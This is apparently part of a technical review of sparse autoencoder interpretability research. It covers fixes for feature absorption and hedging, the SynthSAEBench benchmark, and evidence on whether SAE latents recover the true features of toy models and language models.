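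The researchers could not tune β for a language model by checking the cosine table, so they chose the weights by benchmark scores. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full SAE had weight 1, and each smaller group had the weight of the next larger one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75 gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32.

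With ten random starts per setting, a multiplier around 0.75 beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and sparse probing, and kept absorption low. Spurious concept removal scores, however, were better at higher multipliers.

With ten starts, the gains are unlikely to be noise. But all of these SAEs had an L0 of 40, and two of the same researchers later estimated that the correct value for this layer is about 200 to 250. The best multiplier might be different at that L0, because there would be less pressure to use fewer latents.

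### Pushing a latent away from weak inputs

The December 2024 experiments on broken latents led to a different repair. Mixed latents in those tied SAEs fired strongly on their main feature and weakly on the feature they had mixed in. The researchers therefore set a threshold τ for each latent between the weak and strong peaks, and penalized the latent for pointing towards any input on which it fired at or below the threshold:

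penalty = λ_aux · average of cos(x − b, w)² over inputs and latents with activation ≤ τ

Here b is the bias and w the latent's direction. Latents above their threshold on an input count as zero in the average.

The example latent from the discussion of activation peaks contained feature 7, 0.3 of feature 12 and a small negative component of feature 5. When only feature 12 is on, the latent's cosine with the input is 0.29, which adds 0.08 to the sum, while a clean latent for feature 7 would add nothing. Removing feature 12 from the latent also removes the reason for the negative component of feature 5.

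In the toy model where feature 12 was the parent of features 5 and 7, the penalty restored one clean latent for each of features 4 to 8. When feature 6 was the parent instead, all five latents were clean, but they represented features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The SAE had dropped feature 6, even though representing it reduces the error most. The same thing happened when the 20 features shared 19 dimensions.

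The researchers suspect that the penalty made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6. With perpendicular features, replacing feature 3 with feature 6 in a clean dictionary keeps the penalty at zero and lowers the reconstruction error. The correct dictionary therefore has a lower loss, but training fails to reach it, which supports their explanation.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes the strongest peak belongs to the feature worth keeping. In the single-latent hedging example, the weaker peak comes from the parent alone, so a threshold between the peaks would push the latent away from the parent. The researchers recognise that the penalty should fall on the stronger peak instead in this case. This is also the case that matters for the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE, where they had hoped the two methods might work together.

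The researchers have struggled to make the penalty work on language models. For these models, they propose modelling the peaks statistically, for example as a mixture of normal distributions, instead of using a single threshold.

### Tuning L0 during training

A wrong L0 needs a different fix, and the correct value is unknown in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find it during a single training run by adjusting L0 until c_dec, the average overlap between decoder directions, stopped falling.

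Every 100 training steps, their procedure averages c_dec over the last ten steps, subtracts the previous value, and divides the difference by the latest change in L0. Adam, a standard optimizer, uses this estimated slope to pick the next L0. Optional limits keep each change in L0 from being too small to measure or too large to be safe.

Above the correct L0, c_dec is nearly flat, so its slope gives little guidance. To keep L0 moving down, the method shifts each slope by a tenth of its size. The printed formula makes the slope more negative, which would raise L0 under ordinary gradient descent, so the sign is probably a misprint.

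The search also has to approach the correct L0 from above. In the 50-feature model, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and fell to the correct 11 over 25,000 steps learned the right features. One that started at 2 and rose to 11 over the same period still had many wrong latents 5,000 steps after reaching 11. The search can easily overshoot because c_dec is noisy from step to step and responds to a change in L0 only after many steps.

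The procedure worked very well in toy models but needed heavy tuning on language models. The starting L0, the size of the shift, Adam's learning rate and the limits on each change all had a large effect. The procedure was meant to avoid tuning L0 by hand, so having to tune several other settings instead is not much of a gain. A better optimizer might not help much, because c_dec for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B has a minimum too broad to identify a single best L0. For now, training SAEs at several values of L0 seems safer, though it takes more compute.

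### Pushing decoder directions apart

Automatic tuning uses overlap between latents to choose one number. Several groups have instead added overlap to the loss, so that training changes the decoder directions themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize each latent for its closest neighbour:

penalty = average over latents i of (maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))²

Comparing all pairs would be slow, so at each step they divide the latents at random into chunks and look for neighbours only within each chunk. With 65,536 latents in eight chunks, this takes about an eighth as many comparisons, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the width.

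The penalty is meant to discourage absorbed and composite latents, which overlap with the latents for their parts. A latent for "red square" has a cosine of 0.71 with a latent for "red" if "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong. However, the penalty counts only positive overlap, so if two latents contain 0.2 and −0.3 of the same feature, their cosine of −0.06 raises c_dec but not the penalty.

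At an L0 of 70 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with traditional SAEs. It improved spurious concept removal by 6% and did about as well on other tasks. It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and about 2% more than Matryoshka, and it required little extra computation.

The absorption result is stronger evidence than the cosine and composition results, because it depends on which words make the latents fire. The average cosine between nearest neighbours was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK, but the penalty minimizes something close to this quantity. The composition score also partly measures decoder geometry, because it is based on how well a second SAE can break up the decoder directions.

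The example of a parent feature and a child feature illustrates the penalty's effects and limits. The table compares the three dictionaries from the end of the previous section, all of which reconstruct the data perfectly.

| | Correct | Absorption | Rotated by 45 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared cosine between the two latents | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Active latents, parent alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
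| Active latents, parent and child | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, absorption uses the fewest latents. A strong enough penalty makes absorption no longer the best choice, but the rotated pair remains an option. If the child is present in more than half of the parent's appearances, the rotated pair fires fewer latents on average than the correct pair. In that case, the penalty might replace absorption with rotation, and neither the penalty nor c_dec would show the change.

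The penalty also can't remove hedging when the mixed latents are already perpendicular, as they were in the December 2024 experiments. OrtSAE is therefore best seen as a way to reduce absorption and composites, not a fix for an SAE with too few latents.

Other versions of the penalty share this limit. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK SAE with a penalty on the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of decoder directions, so negative overlap counts too. In a wide SAE, this sum can't fall far below its value for random directions. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared cosine is about 96% of the random average. The penalty can therefore remove systematic overlap but can't make all the decoder directions perpendicular.

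*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second, much smaller dictionary alongside the SAE and penalizes latents whose decoder directions this dictionary can rebuild from a few shared parts. This targets composites more directly, since "red triangle" is easy to build from "red" and "triangle" even if neither has its own latent. The second dictionary has to be small because a large one could copy every latent. But rotating the whole SAE decoder leaves the penalty unchanged, because the second dictionary can rotate with it. The same is true of any penalty that depends only on decoder geometry.

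Including the encoder in the penalty doesn't necessarily help. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder, to discourage duplicates such as several latents for "dog". It reports that this greatly reduces the number of dead latents. In full absorption, though, the parent's encoder (along f₁ − f₂) is perpendicular to the child's decoder (along f₁ + f₂), and the child's encoder is perpendicular to the parent's decoder, so the penalty is zero for absorbed latents.

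A penalty that pushes latents' directions apart can also damage correct latents. If two features have overlapping directions, as those for neighbouring weekdays may, separating their latents moves at least one latent away from its feature.

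## Do the findings hold with thousands of planted features?

Most of the experiments so far planted between two and 50 features, and some of their results may depend on that small number. In the five-feature model, one feature correlates with all the others, so it largely determines the SAE's errors. Among thousands of features, many weak correlations could add up or cancel. Twenty features allow 190 pairwise composites, while 16,384 features allow 134 million, far more than any SAE could hold. Small experiments also tend to use perpendicular features, whereas SAEs trained on language models probably always face features that aren't perpendicular.

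Small models are also hard to compare because each paper builds its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 partly to give researchers one large model for testing every SAE design.

### The benchmark model

| Property | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Features | 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions |
| True L0 | 34 |
| Intended firing rates | From 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest |
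| Average strength | From 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Siblings | Mutually exclusive |
| Correlation | 25 random factors shared by all features |

Each tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees contain 10,880 features in total, and the other 5,504 have no hierarchy. The root features are the most common, and features become rarer further down the tree. Activations have an average length of 28, which is roughly the average in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model that also has 768 dimensions.

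The hierarchy is stricter than these settings suggest. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, the intended rates of a typical parent's four children add up to more than the parent's own rate. Children that exclude one another can't fire that often, so their actual rates are lower than intended. The intended rates of all features add up to about 59 per input, but only about 35 remain after exclusion, close to the stated true L0 of 34. Parents therefore rarely fire alone. A feature one level below a root fires without any of its children in well under 1% of its appearances, compared with 80% for the parent in the four-feature absorption experiment.

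The correlations, by contrast, are weak. In the published procedure, the normal draws for two features typically have a correlation of about ±0.05, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.15 in the benchmark. They consider this roughly equivalent to a billion features in 2,000 dimensions, about the size of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Their paper approximates this average as √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions, which gives only 0.11 for the benchmark. The usual approximation for random directions, √(2 ln N / D), gives 0.16, so the paper's formula is probably missing the factor of 2.

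This measure uses only each feature's nearest neighbour, but a latent picks up interference from every active feature. With 34 features active, the interference is typically about a fifth of a single feature's strength.

### Why the SAEs have only 4,096 latents

The benchmark's instructions recommend a width of 4,096, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider it unrealistic to give the SAE the correct width, because they expect a language model always to have more features than its SAE has latents, and nobody knows how many more.

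A narrow SAE should also have a lower L0 than the full model, as the 50-feature experiments showed. If it represents the 4,096 most common features, their combined L0 is about 25 by the same rough calculation. This agrees well with the L0 of 25 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use in most of their follow-up tests because it seems to suit most designs.

### Five designs compared

L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs were each trained on 200 million samples, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random starts per setting. During training, a controller adjusted the penalties of the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to reach the target L0.

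Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs did the reverse. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between and had nearly identical F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25. So with thousands of features, too, good reconstruction does not imply good latents.

No design came close to recovering the features' directions perfectly. In Chanin's later audit, 35 SAEs covering the same five designs and range of L0 had MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79. The SAEs had still learned a great deal about the features, since a random direction would score about 0.15.

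Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for a linear detector to do much better than the SAEs.

This gap isn't necessarily due to feature mixing. Suppose a feature is on for 0.3% of inputs, always at the same strength, and a latent reads exactly along its direction. With a threshold at three quarters of the feature's strength, interference would make the latent miss about 12% of the feature's appearances and fire wrongly on about 0.02% of inputs. Its F1 would be about 0.91, only slightly above the best SAE's average. A supervised probe can reduce this interference by tilting its direction. The MCC results are therefore better evidence of wrong directions than the F1 results are.

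As L0 rose, recall increased and precision fell. Chanin found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. In the five-feature model, latents barely resembled the features once L0 was more than about 15% too low. Here, the SAEs' directions still partly matched the features at an L0 of 15, about 40% below the estimated 25. A low L0 seems to harm these SAEs more gradually, perhaps because the correlations are much weaker.

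Two details favour the Matryoshka SAEs. First, their smallest group has 128 latents, matching the number of trees, and the 128 roots are also the most common features. In a language model, the most general features needn't be the most common. Second, the researchers gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each group. This improved the results, especially at low L0. These SAEs still had the most dead latents at an L0 of 15, and the researchers suspect that training had settled into a poor solution.

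### Choosing latents one after another

An ordinary SAE computes all its latent activations at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Measure the residual along every decoder direction and pick the latent with the highest reading.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the residual.
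4. Repeat until k latents have been picked.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with TopK, which chooses all its latents before removing anything. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates two properties of the method from the older sparse coding literature. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just used, and it is shorter than before. Both properties hold even if the chosen latent doesn't match a feature that is present.

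An exaggerated example in two dimensions shows how the method can go wrong even with a perfect decoder:

- f₁ = (1, 0), on at strength 1
- f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), on at strength 1
- f₃ = (0.89, 0.45), off

The activation is (1.6, 0.8). Its readings are 1.6 along f₁, 1.6 along f₂ and 1.79 along f₃, so Matching Pursuit picks f₃. Subtracting 1.79f₃ removes the whole activation, apart from rounding, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the only latent that fires belongs to f₃, the one feature that was off.

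A TopK SAE with k = 2 and the same directions in its encoder would activate f₃ along with f₁ or f₂, and its reconstruction would be far too large. Its squared error would be about 2.6, so training would push its encoder away from this mistake. Matching Pursuit subtracts f₃'s contribution before choosing again, so the same mistake doesn't increase its error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether superposition helps Matching Pursuit in this way by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and every design except Matching Pursuit explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it overfits the overlaps between features.

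A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. Even if the residual is unrelated to every latent, the best of 4,096 random directions will line up with it a little. Subtracting that direction removes about 0.9% of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7% in 768, and about 5% in 256. Ten such picks would remove about 8% in 1,536 dimensions and about 40% in 256.

The Matching Pursuit SAEs in these tests also had to pick k latents on every input, even when fewer features were active. The researchers left out early stopping because it complicates training and earlier work had not shown that it improves results. They suggest that overfitting might explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat, since a more expressive encoder has more ways to exploit chance overlaps. This is plausible, but Matching Pursuit is the only more expressive encoder they tested.

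### Changing the data

The designs mostly kept their ranking when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed other parts of the model. With only two children per parent but six levels below each root, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction, while L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure. The pattern was broadly the same when all features fired less often and the SAEs' L0 was reduced to match. However, when feature strengths varied much more, L1 SAEs had the best MCC, and the researchers don't know why.

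Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, and dead latents seemed to cause that exception. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. This fits the small-model finding that SAEs use correlations to reconstruct better, but their latents then match the planted features less well. The effect here was small.

The correlations in this test may have been too weak to show a large effect. The researchers varied a correlation setting from 0 to 0.25, but their procedure shrinks all the correlations if any feature depends too heavily on the shared factors. With 16,384 features and 25 factors, this limit should take effect at a setting of about 0.12. Higher settings would make no difference, and the typical correlation would never exceed about ±0.08.

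They also varied the number of shared factors from 1 to 100, which had almost no effect. By their own formula, the typical correlation grows with the square root of the number of factors, from about ±0.006 to ±0.06, although they say that only the pattern of correlations changes, not their strength. Both experiments therefore show that weak correlations do little harm, but neither shows what correlations as strong as those in the small models would do among thousands of features.

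### Independent tests and random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues built the 3,200-feature model described earlier because previous toy models typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Theirs has 32 times as many features as dimensions, to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in real SAEs. With only 100 dimensions, it also has much more superposition than SynthSAEBench, scoring about 0.37 on the same measure.

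Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage there. When firing rates varied, they recovered somewhat more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. This doesn't contradict the SynthSAEBench results, because the 3,200 features have no hierarchy.

TopK's success is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on how many latents each input can activate, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The original SynthSAEBench comparison included BatchTopK but not TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench, TopK had the highest mean max cosine similarity and Matryoshka the lowest. That score is more lenient than MCC, so it can rank designs differently. Matryoshka's lead seems to depend on the score as well as the data.

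Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, though on language models instead of planted features. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The baselines scored close to trained SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

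Planted features make it possible to calculate how random these baselines are. On SynthSAEBench, a fully frozen decoder would have an MCC of about 0.15, far below any trained SAE. But the soft-frozen decoder's cosine limit of 0.8 lets each latent rotate up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. That direction is about 81 degrees from the nearest feature, so the latent could come within about 45 degrees of the feature. The resulting cosine of about 0.71 is within the range of the trained SAEs, so a soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about the features.

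The fully frozen decoder is therefore the better check on whether a test can detect wrong directions. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 225, it matched the trained SAE on single-latent probing, at 0.70. It did clearly worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 at higher L0, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE.

### Checking language-model tests against known features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether the tests in SAEBench give higher scores to SAEs with better latents. He built versions of three of the tests for the 35 SAEs and measured the rank correlation between each test's scores and MCC. A correlation of 1 means that the test puts the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

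| Test | Rank correlation with MCC |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| Spurious concept removal, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| Spurious concept removal, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, although it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs varied widely. On spurious concept removal, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even with only ten latents removed.

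Some of the evidence for the repairs in the previous section came from targeted probe perturbation and spurious concept removal, and these results weaken it. They don't affect the evidence that the repairs reduce absorption, because Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure.

He also repeated the check on three variants of the benchmark. Among trained SAEs, the correlation between spurious concept removal and MCC ranged from 0.90, when feature strengths varied more, to −0.10, when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so chance could explain much of this range. The failure with the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against the test.

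### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because the linear representation hypothesis holds in it. They conclude from the SAEs' poor results that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the hypothesis. But the benchmark can't show how much of the SAEs' failure on language models has the same cause, since the hypothesis may not hold in those models.

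SynthSAEBench is also difficult in some ways. Its parent features almost never fire alone, its sibling features always exclude one another, and its SAEs have a quarter of the latents they would need. Language models may be easier on some of these points. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations, the hierarchy or the superposition realistically. Failing on SynthSAEBench isn't quite the same as failing a minimum test, because it shows failure with linear features under one demanding set of conditions.

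The narrow width also guarantees some mixing, because hedging lowers the squared error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and argue that a good training method should recover clean features even when it has too few latents. That goal is reasonable, but with so few latents the main comparison can't separate the effects of hierarchy and superposition from those of missing latents. Training the same designs with 16,384 latents would help separate them.

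They also argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces four findings from language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench, SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. The last two are weak evidence, since almost any imperfect detector trained without labels would show them. The Matryoshka result is more specific but rests partly on SAEBench tests that Chanin later found unreliable. The Matching Pursuit result is the most persuasive, because good reconstruction with poor latents is less expected and the superposition experiment gives a plausible reason for it.

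## What can tests on planted features show about language models?

Failure on planted features is more informative than success, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to do better on a language model, where some features may not be directions. This inference is weaker if the toy model is harder than a language model in other ways, as SynthSAEBench may be.

Toy-model results are stronger evidence about language models when researchers find the same fault in a language model with a separate test, as they did for absorption. Otherwise, the inference depends on the toy models' assumptions about features and the latents that match them.

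### When an activation determines its features

Recovery is possible only if an activation fits one sparse set of features better than any other. Donoho and Elad's condition from 2003 uses the spark of a set of directions, the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the theorem that if a description uses fewer features than half the spark, no other description of the same activation uses as few. If two different descriptions each had k active features, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. This is impossible when 2k is smaller than the spark, because any set of that many directions is linearly independent.

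Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- f₁ = (0, 1)
- f₂ = (0.87, −0.5)
- f₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Any two of the three vectors are linearly independent, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the theorem covers only one active feature at a time. The last column below shows what a tied SAE without biases computes when its latents match the features exactly.

| Planted strengths | Activation | Latent activations |
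| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0, 0 | (0, 0.7) | 0.7, 0, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | (0.17, 0.3) | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.3) | 0.3, 0, 0 |

The last two rows have the same activation, so no method can tell them apart. For the middle row, however, if strengths can't be negative, 0.4 and 0.2 are the only two-feature description of the activation, and a search over combinations would find them. The SAE misses them because it takes one reading per latent, and f₂'s reading is zero.

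Sparse descriptions are more likely to be unique in high-dimensional spaces. *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (2021) gives Donoho and Elad's lower bound on the spark, 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In SynthSAEBench, μ is at least 0.15, so this bound guarantees uniqueness for at most three active features, far below the true L0 of 34. But the bound is much too low for random directions. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are almost surely linearly independent, so the spark is 769 and uniqueness holds for up to 384 active features. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) shows that a sparse signal built from a random selection of elements is unlikely to have another equally sparse description, even when the number of active elements is nearly proportional to the dimension.

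So the benchmark's activations probably determine their features if the directions are already known. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that SAE design and training are the bottleneck on this benchmark. The theorem doesn't show whether an SAE can learn the directions or compute the right strengths in one step.

### Shrinking and vanishing

The bottom row of the table comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), which tries to solve for the best SAE exactly. They call the loss of f₂ and f₃ "feature vanishing". In their example of "feature shrinking", one feature has its own axis and two others point in opposite directions along a second axis. When the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature no longer looks strongest. No other method could recover these strengths either, because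 1.0 in one direction and 0.8 in the other leave only 0.2 in the activation.

Their first theorem shows that latents along the planted directions minimise the reconstruction error when overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons. By this result, an SAE can learn every feature's direction correctly and still get the features' strengths wrong. Two further theorems show that, as features become so sparse that inputs almost never contain more than one, this solution recovers the features perfectly and is unique.

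The theorems assume independent features, tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. The results for extreme sparsity also require that no two features have a positive cosine similarity. This is very restrictive because a d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d such directions. Cui and colleagues ran their synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, which exceeds the limit of 40.

The uniqueness claim also seems to fail for a ReLU SAE. Suppose four features point along the positive and negative axes of a plane. Four latents rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct every input perfectly, so without a sparsity penalty they have the same loss as the correct set. Allowing only one active latent per input would fix this. In a d-dimensional space, an SAE with at least 2d latents can similarly use opposite pairs to reach zero error. The first theorem therefore can't hold for SAEs this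 wide when the planted directions leave some error, as they do in the triangle example.

The arithmetic in the examples is still correct, but the conclusion that SAEs generally fail unless features are extremely sparse is too strong. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE found the approximate directions of nearly all the features when they were equally frequent, even though many were on at once.

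The proposed remedy, the reweighted SAE, gives each of the activation's coordinates its own weight γᵢ in the reconstruction error:

loss = Σᵢ γᵢ² (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The method gives smaller weights to coordinates that mix many features. Mixing can't be observed directly, so the method uses a coordinate's variance as a proxy. On synthetic data with features that were not very sparse, it recovered the planted strengths better than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activations about as well. Across the 12 layers of Pythia-160m, it raised the automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

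That gain is hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues found that a trained SAE beat a partly random one by only about three points on a similar test. Reweighting coordinates also helps only if some are cleaner than others, and with random planted directions, as in SynthSAEBench, every coordinate mixes nearly all the features.

### Weekdays in a circle

Toy models also assume that each feature has its own direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in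 one group's reconstructions. Other groups showed the same pattern for months and for years of the twentieth century.

They then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with its average affected the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about the same as guessing, so finding a shape in the activations doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

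The circle also looked continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but doubt that they mean much. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

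They also moved activations around the circle and watched the output. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along an early–late direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the activation at an early layer, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations also formed seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that each context causes for all seven days.

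This makes weekdays a milder exception than they first seemed. Seven directions evenly spaced in a plane are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours, but a researcher could still plant them as seven features, only one of which is on at a time. The uniqueness condition would then hold within the plane.

The result may not extend to other concepts. Days of the week are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model naturally produces. If some features are continuous, a toy model with a fixed list of directions leaves out part of the problem.

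### Strength as information

Uncertainty about the day instead moved the activation towards the centre along one day's direction, so the direction identified the day while the distance from the centre reflected confidence in it. When a prompt changed from firmly committing to one day to splitting evenly between two, the average distance fell by 21–27%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found a stronger case in a small transformer trained to copy two symbols in order. The model has no separate feature for order and represents it by the relative strength of the two symbols' features. In one SAE, a single latent's activation correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first symbol than to the second. For 98% of latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling that single latent swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and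 77.8% of those where it was active.

Toy models can represent graded features, since planted strengths already vary. The problem is mainly in the scoring, because F1 measures only whether this latent fires, not how strongly. Correlating each latent's activation with its planted feature's strength would help, and would also detect partial absorption. But in most toy data the strengths are random noise around a mean, so the data lacks relations between strengths, like the one that represents order here.

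### Latents that fire together

Researchers plant correlated features because they expect features in language to be correlated. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of SAE latents fire on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and compared this with the rate expected if the latents were independent. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and some more often. They then linked latents that often fired together, scoring each pair by the share of tokens on which both fired, out of those on which at least one did. Most latents were not linked to any others, and the clusters that did form were smaller in wider SAEs.

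Some clusters had a joint meaning. In Gemma, a latent for "some of" and one for "all of" both fired on phrases for quantities in between, such as "many of", and their relative strength varied with the quantity. In GPT-2, several latents for different senses of "how" fired together when the sense was ambiguous. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence for treating the whole set of active latents as the unit of analysis.

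The isolated latents do not show that most features are independent. Clarke and colleagues raised the threshold for a link until no cluster had more than 200 latents, so the number of isolated latents depends partly on that choice. Absorption also hides correlations. In the four-feature absorption experiment, the parent and child features fire together in a fifth of the cases where either fires. After full absorption, their latents never fire together, so the score is zero. Wider SAEs absorb more, which could explain part of the decline in clusters. Clarke and colleagues attribute the decline to finer-grained latents that fire more independently, and both explanations could be true.

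### Whether there is one correct dictionary

A language model might not have a single list of correct features the way a toy model does. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs of different widths learn the same features by adding each latent from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, meaning a cosine similarity below 0.7. These latents, one of which fired on "make sure", tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction. The others tended to make it worse by duplicating what it already represented.

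The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. The larger ones had the opposite problem, since some of their latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE. The second SAE, which broke up the "Einstein" latent, explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, using about four parts per latent.

Toy models predict both results even when a correct list of features exists, because a narrow SAE misses features and a wide one has room for composites. The findings therefore leave open whether the language model itself has one correct list, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about this.

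SAEs of the same width can also learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. They shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs.

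The agreement depended on the design and on L0:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at most 5% of other runs | Latents found in at least 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

Agreement across runs can detect something that other tests miss, but it doesn't show that the latents are correct. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across runs, although some of those SAEs still got high scores for automated interpretability. But a single hedged latent has one best direction, which contains both parent and child, so every successful run should find the same mixture. TopK SAEs also agreed more at lower L0, where the toy results predict more mixing.

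SAE runs can also disagree when a correct list of features exists, so disagreement doesn't prove that there isn't one. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with surplus latents, two runs matched each other less well than they matched the planted features.

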